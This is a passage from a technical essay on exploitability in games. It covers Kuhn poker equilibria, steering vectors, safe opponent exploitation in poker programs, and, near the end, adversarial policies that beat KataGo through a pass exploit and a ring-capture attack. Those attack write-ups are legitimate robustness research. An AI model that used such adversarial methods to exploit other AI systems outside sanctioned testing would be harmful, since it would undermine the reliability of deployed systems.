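The second player's best response is to always call with the queen (s = 1), because the first bracket in the formula is now −3δ. The other bracket is still zero, so nothing else the second player does can increase the first player's loss.

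Now suppose the opponent always folds the queen to a bet but otherwise plays the equilibrium. A bluff into the queen wins one chip instead of losing one, an improvement of two. A bluff into the king still costs one extra chip. The result changes by

δ · (2 − 1) / 6 = +δ/6

With δ = 0.1, the steered player gains about 0.017 chips a hand from the folder and loses about 0.033 to the best responder. If these are the only two possible opponents, the extra bluffing raises the player's expected winnings when the chance of meeting the folder is above two thirds. As in rock-paper-scissors, that threshold doesn't depend on δ.

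In the most extreme form of this deviation, a player who starts at c = 0 bluffs with every jack. This raises the player's average result against the folder from −1/18 to +1/9 per hand, but lowers the worst case to −7/18.

The same algebra gives the exploitability of any first-player strategy without dominated moves:

exploitability = [q − j − ⅓ + max(0, 3j − k) + max(0, 1 + k − 3q)] / 6

Starting from the family, and changing one probability at a time where there is room to do so, the costs are as follows.

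| Change of size δ | Worst-case cost per hand | How the opponent takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff more with the jack | δ/3 | Always calls with the queen |
| Bluff less with the jack | δ/6 | Always folds the queen to a bet |
| Bet the king more | δ/6 | Always bluffs with the jack after a check, always folds the queen to a bet |
| Bet the king less | δ/6 | Never bluffs, always calls with the queen |
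| Call more with the queen | δ/6 | Never bluffs |
| Call less with the queen | δ/3 | Always bluffs with the jack after a check |

Every entry is proportional to δ, as expected at a corner, but the slope depends on the direction of the deviation. Bluffing too much loses twice as much as bluffing too little by the same amount.

### Moving along the whole family

There is one direction with no cost: raise the jack bluff by δ, the king bet by 3δ and the queen call by δ, all together. This keeps the player inside the family. One might expect it to earn something against the opponent who folds too many queens, since it includes the extra bluffs that earned δ/6. It earns nothing:

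- **Jack:** the extra bluffs gain δ/6, as before.
- **King:** betting into a queen wins one chip, and so does checking, because the queen folds to a bet and checks after a check. Betting into a jack also wins one chip, but checking wins 4/3 on average, because the jack bluffs a third of the time and loses two. The extra 3δ of betting therefore costs 3δ · ⅓ · ⅙ = δ/6.
- **Queen:** an extra call gains three chips against a bluffing jack, which bets a third of the time, and loses one against a king, which always bets. These cancel.

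The total is δ/6 − δ/6 + 0 = 0. The player gains when bluffs make the opponent fold queens, but to balance those bluffs the player has to bet kings that would have earned more by checking to induce a bet.

For any b and s, the three changes sum to zero, with δ(1 − 3s)/6 for the jack, 3δ(s − b)/6 for the king and δ(3b − 1)/6 for the queen. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) conclude in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* that, as long as neither side makes dominated moves, a first player who stays in equilibrium loses 1/18 a hand and has to leave equilibrium to profit from the opponent's errors.

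The result is different against opponents who do make dominated moves. b and s don't cover these mistakes, so the family's two balancing conditions don't cancel their effect. If the second player calls a bet with the jack, for instance, every bet with the king against a jack wins an extra chip, and members with a higher c bet the king more often. The next table assumes that the opponent makes one mistake at every opportunity.

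| Second player's mistake | First player's result | At c = 0 | At c = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds the queen to a bet | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Bluffs with the jack after a check | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Calls a bet with the jack | c/2 − 1/18 | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| Folds the king to a bet | c/2 − 1/18 | −1/18 | 1/9 |
| Checks the king after a check | c/6 | 0 | 1/18 |
| Bets the queen after a check | 1/9 − c/2 | 1/9 | −1/18 |

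The choice of c can change the payoff here by up to a sixth of a chip, three times the size of the game value, without lowering the worst-case payoff. The best c depends on the opponent. Checking the king is best against someone who bets queens after a check, while betting it every time is best against someone who calls with jacks.

Equal-value choices can also differ in how much they reveal about the opponent. Hoehn and colleagues had the first player use one member of the family while estimating the opponent's habits, then switch to the best response to that estimate. In matches of 200 hands, the first player typically did better overall, against all six opponents tried, when it started with a member that bet the king more than about 70% of the time (c above 0.23). Betting more often presumably gives the first player more chances to see what the opponent does with the queen.

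An ordinary steering vector can push a player out of this family. Suppose a network plays the middle member, c = 1/6, and a vector for "aggression" adds 0.2 to the score for betting or calling at all three of these decisions, before the network turns scores into probabilities. The jack bluff rises from 16.7% to 19.6%, and the king bet and queen call both rise from 50% to 55%. To stay in the family at that level of bluffing, the king bet would need to rise to 59% and the queen call only to 53%. The exploitability formula gives a cost of about 0.01 chips a hand, nearly a fifth of the game value, even though the player's behaviour hardly changes.

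### Choosing an equilibrium during training

Training can also bias an agent toward one member of the family, which changes the strategy it learns without intervening on its activations.

Even without steering, different training methods settle on different members of the equilibrium family. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, June 2026) solved Kuhn poker with several algorithms. CFR⁺, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization, ended at c = 0.068. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepMind's Stratego agent DeepNash, ended at c = 0.180, close to the family's most random member at c = 0.201.

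R-NaD's choice comes from its reference policy, a strategy that training keeps pulling the agent toward. At each decision point, Leal's version of the update is

log(new policy) = m · [log(current policy) + η·Q] + (1 − m) · log(reference) + constant

where Q is the value of each action, η is the step size and m = 1/(1 + ηλ), so a larger λ means a stronger pull. From time to time the algorithm resets the reference to the current policy, which lets training reach an exact equilibrium instead of a compromise between winning and staying close to the reference. If the reference starts out uniform, giving every action the same probability, the agent ends up at or near the most random equilibrium.

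In September, Leal (2026) tried setting the reference policy on purpose in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*. The experiments covered Kuhn poker and four games small enough to write as a payoff table, each with a known family of equilibria. Two of the four are matching pennies with added "safe" actions that always yield the game value, so a player can mix them in freely. For each game, Leal picked nine equilibria from the family, started the reference policy at each one, and trained with 20 random seeds.

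The trained agents ended up an average of 0.007 away from the requested member, on scales that run from 0 to at most 1 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.015). In Kuhn poker the average error was 0.0056. Median exploitability was 5 × 10⁻⁵. (Leal's measure adds both players' shortfalls, so it is not directly comparable with the one-sided figures for Kuhn poker above.)

The reference determined where the agents finished, regardless of their starting strategy. Agents that started at c = 0.05 with a reference at 0.30 finished at 0.300, and agents that started at 0.30 with a reference at 0.05 finished at 0.050.

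The average hides one bad case. In a game with a lopsided family of equilibria, agents asked for one near the upper end, at 0.32, reached one at 0.186 instead. A check of exploitability alone would have missed this failure because the agents still reached an equilibrium.

Across the nine steered versions in Kuhn poker, the worst-case value stayed at about −0.0556, with a range of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. In theory the value must be the same for every version, so this mainly confirms that training had converged. Results against fixed weak opponents did depend on the version. Against an opponent who folds too often, the first player's result rose with each increase in c.

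That fits the table of mistakes if the opponent folds more often with every card, and so folds some kings. An opponent who only folded too many queens would have produced a flat line. The same reasoning would explain why, in the June study, the R-NaD strategy did at least as well as the CFR⁺ strategy against every over-folding and over-calling opponent. Over-callers call with some jacks, and a higher c also earns more against that mistake. The largest difference was 0.018 chips a hand, because these opponents were only partly wrong and the two strategies were only 0.11 apart.

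Steering raised exploitability substantially when the reference was fixed and lay outside the family of equilibria. Leal built such references by mixing an equilibrium with uniform play, and steering toward them gave exploitability between 0.08 and 0.25. In Kuhn poker, weakening the pull toward the reference lowered exploitability from 0.25 to 0.085, but weakening it further raised exploitability to 0.195 as training became unstable. Even 0.085 is large for Kuhn poker, since it exceeds the magnitude of the game's value, −0.056.

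Pushing play roughly in a desired direction also gave less control than setting a precise target. Leal tried a reference that only tilted play toward the safer action, this time with the usual resets. The theory that predicted the other outcomes fairly well predicted c = 0.029 for this agent, but it reached 0.115. The agent was still very close to equilibrium, with an exploitability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, because training kept adjusting the rest of its strategy to fit the tilt. If a steering vector added to a finished network makes it bluff more often with a jack, no training follows to adjust how often it bets with a king or calls with a queen.

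### Steering with internal directions in Goofspiel and bargaining

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tests whether features from a sparse autoencoder steer game-playing networks better than random directions do. The networks play Goofspiel and a bargaining game.

In this version of Goofspiel, each player starts with cards numbered 1 to 7. Seven prize cards come up one at a time, from 7 down to 1. Both players bid a card at the same time, the higher bid wins the prize, and both players discard the cards they bid. A player's result is their own points minus their opponent's, so the game is zero-sum.

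The bargaining game is not zero-sum. Two players divide a pool of items, and each knows only their own valuation of the items. *Available games*, the game list for the OpenSpiel software library, which Xiao and Wilson used, traces the game to a 2017 paper by Lewis and colleagues. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a game from the same source and points out that both players want a deal, and that some divisions are worth more in total than others. The bargaining results are therefore evidence only about how well steering controls behaviour.

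The agents had two hidden layers of 128 units. They were trained against an opponent that moves at random rather than by self-play, and nothing in that training would make them near-optimal. In Goofspiel, it pushes them away from optimal play. The best plan made in advance against a random bidder is to bid the card that matches the prize, 7 for the 7 and so on down, which wins by eight points on average. An opponent who knows this plan can bid the 1 on the first prize, then outbid the agent by one on every later prize, and win 21 to 7.

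Xiao and Wilson trained autoencoders with 192 features on the agents' activations. In Goofspiel, they chose two features to combine into a steering direction, using only the network's geometry and no rewards. For comparison, they used the same procedure to select directions from eight random dictionaries of the same size. The network's last layer stretches some directions much more than others, and they repeated the test with this stretching removed from the autoencoder's input, partly kept, and fully kept.

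In this experiment, "gain" means the rise in the agent's average bid on prize cards 5 to 7, not a gain in points.

| Stretching by the last layer | Variance the autoencoder reproduces | Gain, selected features | Gain, best random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 86% | 0.0319 | 0.0523 |
| Partly kept | 82% | 0.0613 | 0.0692 |
| Fully kept | 77% | 0.0536 | 0.0954 |

The best random directions moved the bids more than the selected features did in all three cases. The comparison favors the random directions, because each was the best of eight attempts while each feature was a single selection. But if the features had captured something like "value the big prizes", they should still have moved the bids much more. The autoencoder that reproduced the activations best also gave the weakest steering. All the effects are small, with the largest less than a tenth of a card.

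Xiao and Wilson measured the target behaviour, side effects on other choices, the score and agreement with the unsteered agent. None of these is a worst-case result. Higher bids on the big prizes could raise or lower the score, depending on how the opponent bids on the small ones.

In bargaining, the selected features worked about as well as directly raising the target action's score, because their combined direction was almost the same as the direction that raises that score. At most 7.5% of its length pointed anywhere else. The researchers had also developed this intervention after looking at the agents they tested it on.

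In a stricter bargaining test, even an optimized vector applied unchanged in every situation missed 51% of the improvement available to an ideal intervention that could vary by situation. Learned features that acted only when naturally active beat the strongest control by 2.4% of that improvement, less than the 5% that Xiao and Wilson had required in advance. Learned features did pass a similar test on a language model choosing between emotion labels, so their failure in games does not show that the method fails in general.

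### Why large networks may differ

Kuhn poker shows that a player can change style substantially without lowering their worst-case payoff, but only by changing several probabilities in fixed proportion. The new style may earn nothing extra, even from an opponent with an obvious weakness. Leal's experiments show that training can find such changes when someone specifies the target exactly. But the experiments covered only games with 2 to 12 decision points and used exact action values.

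The agents in most of those experiments were lookup tables, in which each probability can change separately. A network uses the same weights for many decisions, so a change meant for one can affect others. Leal repeated the Kuhn experiment with two tiny networks. One, an ordinary network with 770 parameters, followed the requests as well as the table did. The other had an attention layer, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input against each other. Its results varied about 1.6 times as much from seed to seed, even after Leal matched the two networks' sizes and learning rates. Networks for chess and Go are vastly larger, and nobody can list those games' equilibrium families to use as targets.

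The first player in Kuhn poker can start with exactly zero exploitability, so any change that takes it outside the family of equilibrium strategies worsens its worst case. But a large network's starting exploitability is unknown, so steering may have room to improve its worst case.

The choice between equal-value strategies could matter more in large games than it did in Leal's comparison, where it made a difference of 0.018 chips. Kuhn poker has only a handful of dominated mistakes, and only those mistakes made one member of the family better than another. In an objectively drawn chess position, a fallible opponent has many more ways to go wrong. Leal found that the choice mattered more in Kuhn poker than in the games without a sequence of moves, but a single sequential game is weak evidence for a trend.

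## Poker programs that give up safety to exploit weak opponents

The first player in Kuhn poker must leave equilibrium and accept some risk to profit from an opponent who folds too many queens. Poker researchers have worked out how to earn the most for a given amount of risk, and steering vectors can be judged against their results. The programs below either solve for a new strategy or learn one in training, rather than changing a network's activations.

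### The most profitable strategy at each level of risk

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe strategies for agent modelling in games*, proposed that a player first choose a limit ε on its exploitability, then play whichever strategy within that limit earns the most against a model of the opponent. This strategy is an ε-safe best response. It is the equilibrium strategy that does best against this opponent when ε = 0, and an ordinary best response when there is no limit.

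Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose an opponent throws scissors 53% of the time, and rock and paper 23% each.

| Player's strategy | Gain per game against this opponent | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| ε-safe, ε = 0.15: 48% rock, 18% paper, 33% scissors | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| ε-safe, ε = ⅓: ⅔ rock, ⅓ scissors | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Full best response: always rock | 0.30 | 1 |
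| Always rock in a third of games, equilibrium in the rest | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Risking the first third of a point captures two thirds of the possible gain, and risking the other two thirds of a point adds only the remaining third. The last row is a simple compromise that *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) uses as a baseline, in which the player tosses a biased coin before each game to choose between the best response and the equilibrium. This mixture risks as much as the ε-safe strategy with ε = ⅓ and earns half as much. Steering an equilibrium player toward rock, by taking probability equally from paper and scissors, produces this kind of mixture.

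In large games, ε-safe best responses are hard to compute directly. In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a practical way to find them, the restricted Nash response:

1. Build a model of the opponent, for example from records of past hands.
2. Change the game so that, before each hand, a hidden random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise the opponent plays freely.
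3. Solve the changed game for an equilibrium, and play the agent's side of it in the real game.

The free opponent will choose a best response to the agent. If y is the model and W(x) is the worst-case result of strategy x, the agent is therefore looking for the x that maximises

p · u(x, y) + (1 − p) · W(x)

With p = 0 this is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

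For any p above 0 and below 1, the solution x is also an ε-safe best response, where ε is the exploitability of x. This means that no strategy with exploitability ε or less earns more than x against the model. If some strategy x′ did, W(x′) would be at least W(x) and u(x′, y) would be greater than u(x, y), so x′ would score higher on the formula and x would not be the solution.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted response stays at equilibrium until p reaches 62.5%. It then jumps to playing rock ⅔ of the time and scissors ⅓ of the time, and at 87% it jumps to always playing rock. Larger games have many more such jumps, so the trade-off between risk and gain looks like a smooth curve.

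### Brittle best responses in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested both kinds of response in two-player limit Texas hold'em, against seven existing programs. They typically watched each program play 5 million hands, built a model from how often it chose each action, and computed responses in a simplified game with 6.45 billion states. For the restricted responses, they chose p so that exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand.

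Each row of the next table shows how three players did against one program. The players are CFR5, which plays close to equilibrium, and the two responses designed for that program. The last two columns show how the same two responses did on average against all seven programs and CFR5.

| Target program | CFR5 | Full best response | Restricted response | Full, all eight | Restricted, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
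| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The full best responses beat their targets but usually lost to other opponents. A60 is a very weak program, yet every full response designed for a different opponent lost to it. Even a small error in the opponent model considerably reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran, but against S1239 the full response to S1399 won 75 millibets a hand, while the response designed for S1239 won 106. With restricted responses, the same substitution reduced winnings by only 6 millibets a hand.

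The restricted responses won much more than CFR5 from their targets, but their averages against all eight opponents are close to CFR5's average of 56 millibets a hand. For most of them, worse results against the other opponents cancelled the gain from the target, and all seven lost to CFR5, by 11 to 45 millibets a hand. A restricted response is therefore worth using if the agent has a good idea of whom it is playing.

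An agent can also learn during the match which response to use against its opponent. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four responses to choose from in matches of 1,000 hands. They tested it against two programs that had not been used to build the responses. The algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium player when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among full best responses.

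Restricted responses still depend on the quality of the opponent model. Johanson and Bowling found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the agent more exploitable and also less profitable against the real opponent. Records of the opponent playing against itself were useless because they left too many situations unobserved. Their remedy, the data biased response, sets a separate p for each decision point. In one version, p is zero where the agent has never seen the opponent act and rises to its maximum after ten observations. These responses stayed profitable with as few as 100 observed games, though the gain was very small. A steering vector has the same strength in every position, so its strength can't be reduced only where there is little evidence about the opponent.

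### Spending only what the opponent has given away

In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking its expected result over a whole match. Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that this is possible when some equilibrium strategy earns more than the game value against the opponent's play. The surplus is called a gift, and the agent can risk that much later.

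Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy earns zero whatever the opponent plays. In Kuhn poker, an opponent who folds the queen gives no gift either, because every equilibrium strategy for the first player still earns −1/18. An opponent who calls a bet with the jack does give a gift, because the first player's equilibrium strategies that bet the king then earn more than −1/18.

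The agent keeps a running account, k, which starts at zero. After each hand it updates the account:

new k = k + u(x, τ) − v*

Here x is the strategy the agent just used, and τ is the opponent's best strategy against x among those that include the action the opponent actually took. On the next hand, the agent may use any strategy with exploitability at most k. Winning a big pot through lucky cards does not increase k, because u is an average over all deals.

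Suppose an agent playing first in Kuhn poker always bets the king, bluffs with a third of its jacks, and sees the opponent call with a jack. Even if the opponent otherwise plays as well as possible, the agent's expected result is 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of −1/18, so the account rises by 1/6. Raising the jack bluff from ⅓ to 5/6 does exactly 1/6 worse than equilibrium play in the worst case, so the account covers one hand of it. If the opponent punishes the bluff, the account returns to zero and the agent goes back to equilibrium. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu et al., 2022) points out that the expected result over the whole match can never be worse than that of equilibrium play.

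McCracken and Bowling had used a looser cap on risk, which also works in games without gifts. Their agent's risk allowance grows by a small amount each game, such as 1/t in game t. Over 1,000 games, it grows by about 7.5 points, or 0.0075 per game. The average risk approaches zero as the match gets longer, so safety is guaranteed only in the limit.

Large poker programs start out exploitable, so they cannot guarantee the game value. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v* in the account with the starting strategy's worst-case result. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that the traditional standard of safety is too strict for such programs. A steered poker agent could use the same account and switch its vector on only when k is at least the steered strategy's exploitability, but someone would have to know that exploitability first.

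### Why solving for a compromise beats mixing in a best response

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured the trade-off exactly in Leduc hold'em. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, a shared card appears between two rounds of betting, and pairing the shared card wins. The most exploitable strategy loses about 6.1 chips a hand.

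With a perfect model of an opponent who calls far too often, the restricted response at p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. A player who chose randomly between the equilibrium and the best response would have to choose the best response half the time to capture half the gain, and would generally be far more exploitable.

A best response is highly exploitable because it is chosen without regard to its worst case. At equilibrium, several actions have the same expected value at many decision points. If the opponent deviates even slightly, one of those actions becomes a little better, and the best response plays it every time. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who throws scissors 35% of the time is to always play rock, which gains about 0.03 points per game but could lose a full point per game to an opponent who switches to paper.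 When Li and Huang plotted the trade-off between exploitation and safety for several Leduc opponents, the most exploitable strategy was the full best response to the mildest opponent, with an exploitability of 3.01 chips a hand.

Some of the risk brings no gain. Against the Kuhn opponent who always folds queens but otherwise plays the equilibrium, the first player's best response is to bluff with every jack and never bet the king. How often it calls with the queen doesn't affect its gain. A program that always calls with the queen, or always folds it, has an exploitability of 4/9 of a chip. Calling a third of the time lowers that to 1/3 without reducing the gain. Solving for a restricted response settles such ties in the safest way, and it first takes the opportunities that gain the most for their risk. A coin toss scales down the whole best response, including the parts that carry a high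 risk for a tiny gain.

Li and Huang built this into an agent that learns about its opponent during play. It compares the opponent's action frequencies with those at equilibrium and treats a difference as real only after a statistical test confirms it. It then solves restricted responses at several values of p, computes the exact exploitability of each, and plays only those within a set limit, here 0.15 chips a hand. They tested it against 24 artificial opponents for 800 hands at a time.

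| Method | Average gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss, best response to the model in half of hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Cautious switching rule | 0.034 | Not given |

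The coin toss used the same opponent model and earned slightly more, but it exceeded the risk budget by a factor of 13.6. The switching rule plays equilibrium, tries a best response in occasional hands, and adopts it fully only after those hands have shown a profit. Li and Huang's agent earned 6.2 times as much as the switching rule, which lost to three opponents because it kept losing money on trial hands without deciding whether to switch.

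The restricted response with a fixed p did almost as well as the full system and stayed within budget, so most of the improvement over the coin toss came from solving for a compromise. The exploitability check is useful because nobody knows in advance which p is safe. In a smaller comparison, a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

The check also protects the agent from opponents who adapt. When an opponent computed a new best response each time the agent changed strategy, the agent's expected loss never exceeded 0.063 chips a hand. The same system without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand. In another test, the opponent pretended to be weak, waited for the agent to start exploiting it, and then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

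But confirming a weakness can take thousands of hands. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly at many decision points instead of making a few obvious blunders. In tests of different match lengths, the agent found something to exploit in only one of these twelve within 800 hands, and in seven within 5,000.

A steering vector for "aggression" contains no information about a particular opponent's weaknesses or the agent's own worst case, and no solver adjusts the agent's other decisions to limit its losses. A vector fitted to beat one opponent resembles an approximate best response more than a restricted response, unless the fitting also penalises exploitability. The fitting could use the restricted-response formula as its objective, but a single vector can make far fewer independent adjustments than a solver can.

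Li and Huang's check applies to steered agents because it evaluates a complete strategy, however it was produced. The check took three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em. A researcher could steer a Leduc network at many strengths, compute the gain and exploitability at each, and compare the gains with those of restricted responses that are equally exploitable. No such exact check is available for chess or Go.

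### What a fixed bias toward one style costs

Some of the artificial opponents in this research resemble steered agents. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) converted the action probabilities of a Leduc equilibrium strategy to log-odds, added a fixed bias toward a playing style and a little random noise, and converted the result back to probabilities. A steering vector that adds constants to a network's final action scores would have much the same effect, except that Caen and colleagues did not change decisions where the equilibrium plays one action with certainty.

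| Style | Exploitability at bias strength 0.35 | At strength 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, rarely raises | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Calls too much | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Tight and passive | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Folds too much | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Raises constantly | 0.46 | 1.26 |

The figures are in big blinds per hand. Every style made the near-perfect starting strategy exploitable, as must happen in theory when a change moves a strategy out of equilibrium. Doubling the bias multiplied exploitability by 1.4 to 2.7. The increase can be less than double because equal steps in log-odds trace a curve in strategy space, and noise may also contribute.

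Changing a program's style can add much less exploitability when a solver adjusts the rest of the strategy. Johanson and Bowling made an overly aggressive hold'em program by solving a game in which the winner of each pot receives 7% extra and the loser pays the normal amount. Under the normal rules, a best response in the same simplified game wins only 28 millibets a hand from this program. This result isn't directly comparable with the Leduc styles because the games and units differ, but it shows that a program can be noticeably aggressive and still close to optimal.

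### Agents that learn to exploit

AlphaExploitem learns to exploit opponents through training, without solving for a response. Murgoci and colleagues gave the agent a memory of all previous hands against the current opponent, and trained it against strong versions of itself, older versions and a set of deliberately flawed players. In Leduc hold'em it won roughly 1 big blind a hand from the flawed players, while a similar agent trained only against strong versions of itself won about 0.5.

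Equilibrium play already wins a good part of this total, so the extra gain from exploitation is smaller than the total. The best-response row averages the limits that Murgoci and colleagues computed for each opponent.

| Player | Winnings from flawed players used in training | From new flawed players |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem with its memory hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
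| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem gained 0.6 to 0.7 over equilibrium. With its memory hidden, it played one general strategy against every opponent and did little better than equilibrium. A steering vector left on for every opponent has the same limitation, because it also doesn't adapt to each one.

AlphaExploitem lost only slightly to an equilibrium player in Leduc. This is weak evidence of safety, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always chooses rock breaks even against one. Murgoci and colleagues don't report the agent's exploitability. They also assume that flawed opponents don't adapt, and none of their test opponents learns during a match. An opponent who played badly at first and then changed, like the one in Li and Huang's test, might win back a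 lot.

StratFormer, which Caen and colleagues trained against biased opponents, shows that recognising a weakness is easier than profiting from it. On average it earned 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play, but about two thirds of the total gain came from the most extreme constant raiser. Against the milder of the two players who call too much, it earned 0.171 big blinds a hand less than equilibrium play. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too often against an opponent who rarely folds. It also lost 0.05 big blinds a hand to an equilibrium player.

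### Purification, an untargeted change that can help

The programs described so far depart from equilibrium to suit an opponent. In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) found that purification, which makes a program always choose its most probable action, can help without any information about the opponent. Thresholding, a milder version, removes only actions whose probabilities fall below a cutoff and rescales the remaining probabilities.

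This would be a bad idea for an exact equilibrium strategy in a game that needs randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, it could turn a nearly even mixture into always playing rock. But large poker programs at the time solved a simplified game that treated many different hands as identical, then used the solution in the real game. Their exact probabilities were partly artefacts of the simplification, and the actions they rarely chose were more likely to be mistakes.

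Ganzfried and colleagues solved 24 simplified versions of Leduc hold'em and played the resulting strategies against a true equilibrium strategy. Purification improved 19 of the 24 strategies. The smallest loss by any strategy was 43.8 millibets a hand before purification and 1.9 after. Four of the five strategies that got worse came from the crudest simplification, in which the player couldn't tell a jack from a king before the shared card appeared. The fifth assumed that the opponent had this limitation.

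The purified program also won the total-winnings event for two-player no-limit hold'em at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It beat a version of itself with a 15% threshold by 0.08 big blinds per hand. Most programs there played fixed strategies, so few opponents were trying to exploit its lack of randomness.

The effect on the worst case varied by program. The next table gives exploitability in the full game of limit hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

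| Change | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Remove actions below 5% | 326 | 244 |
| Remove actions below 15% | 318 | 259 |
| Remove actions below 25% | 335 | 278 |
| Full purification | 350 | 437 |

GS6 was far from optimal, so a crude change like thresholding could improve its worst case, and a moderate threshold helped most. Hyperborean was less exploitable to begin with, and each increase in the threshold made it more exploitable. Ganzfried and colleagues suspect that Hyperborean's simplified game was closer to the real one, which would have left fewer errors for thresholding to remove.

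Steering could improve a flawed network's worst case in the same way if the vector corrected a common error. Purification could be expected to do this because unlikely actions were often mistakes. Expecting the same of an aggression vector would require evidence that the network plays too timidly.

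## Superhuman Go programs that lose to trained adversaries

Thresholding made the poker program GS6 safer because GS6 started out far from optimal. The best Go programs beat every human professional but can also be far from optimal, although nobody can calculate their exploitability. The best-studied example is KataGo, an open-source program in the AlphaZero style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though this opponent loses to human amateurs.

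### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. Its search used KataGo's policy output to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

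The adversary began training against an early, weaker version of KataGo, because a player with random weights learns little from losing every game to a strong opponent. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After the adversary reached the latest version, the amount of search KataGo used increased in steps. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

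The first adversary exploited how games end and are scored. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, two passes in a row end the game, and a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

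Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program. The rule changed neither weights nor activations and only slightly weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With 2,048 visits a move, the modified program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original. But a new adversary, trained against the modified program, exploited a weakness that was much harder to fix.

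### The ring attack

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

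| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but not enough to stop it from losing, even though the adversary used only 600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

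Humans can copy the adversary's method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The trained adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

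KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent cannot fill. Players usually treat an eye as false if the opponent holds two of its four diagonal neighbours. This shortcut can fail when a group loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes can keep the whole loop alive. Loops are rare in self-play, so the network evaluates them as it learned to evaluate ordinary groups. Humans also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand the exception once someone explains it.

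### What the activations show

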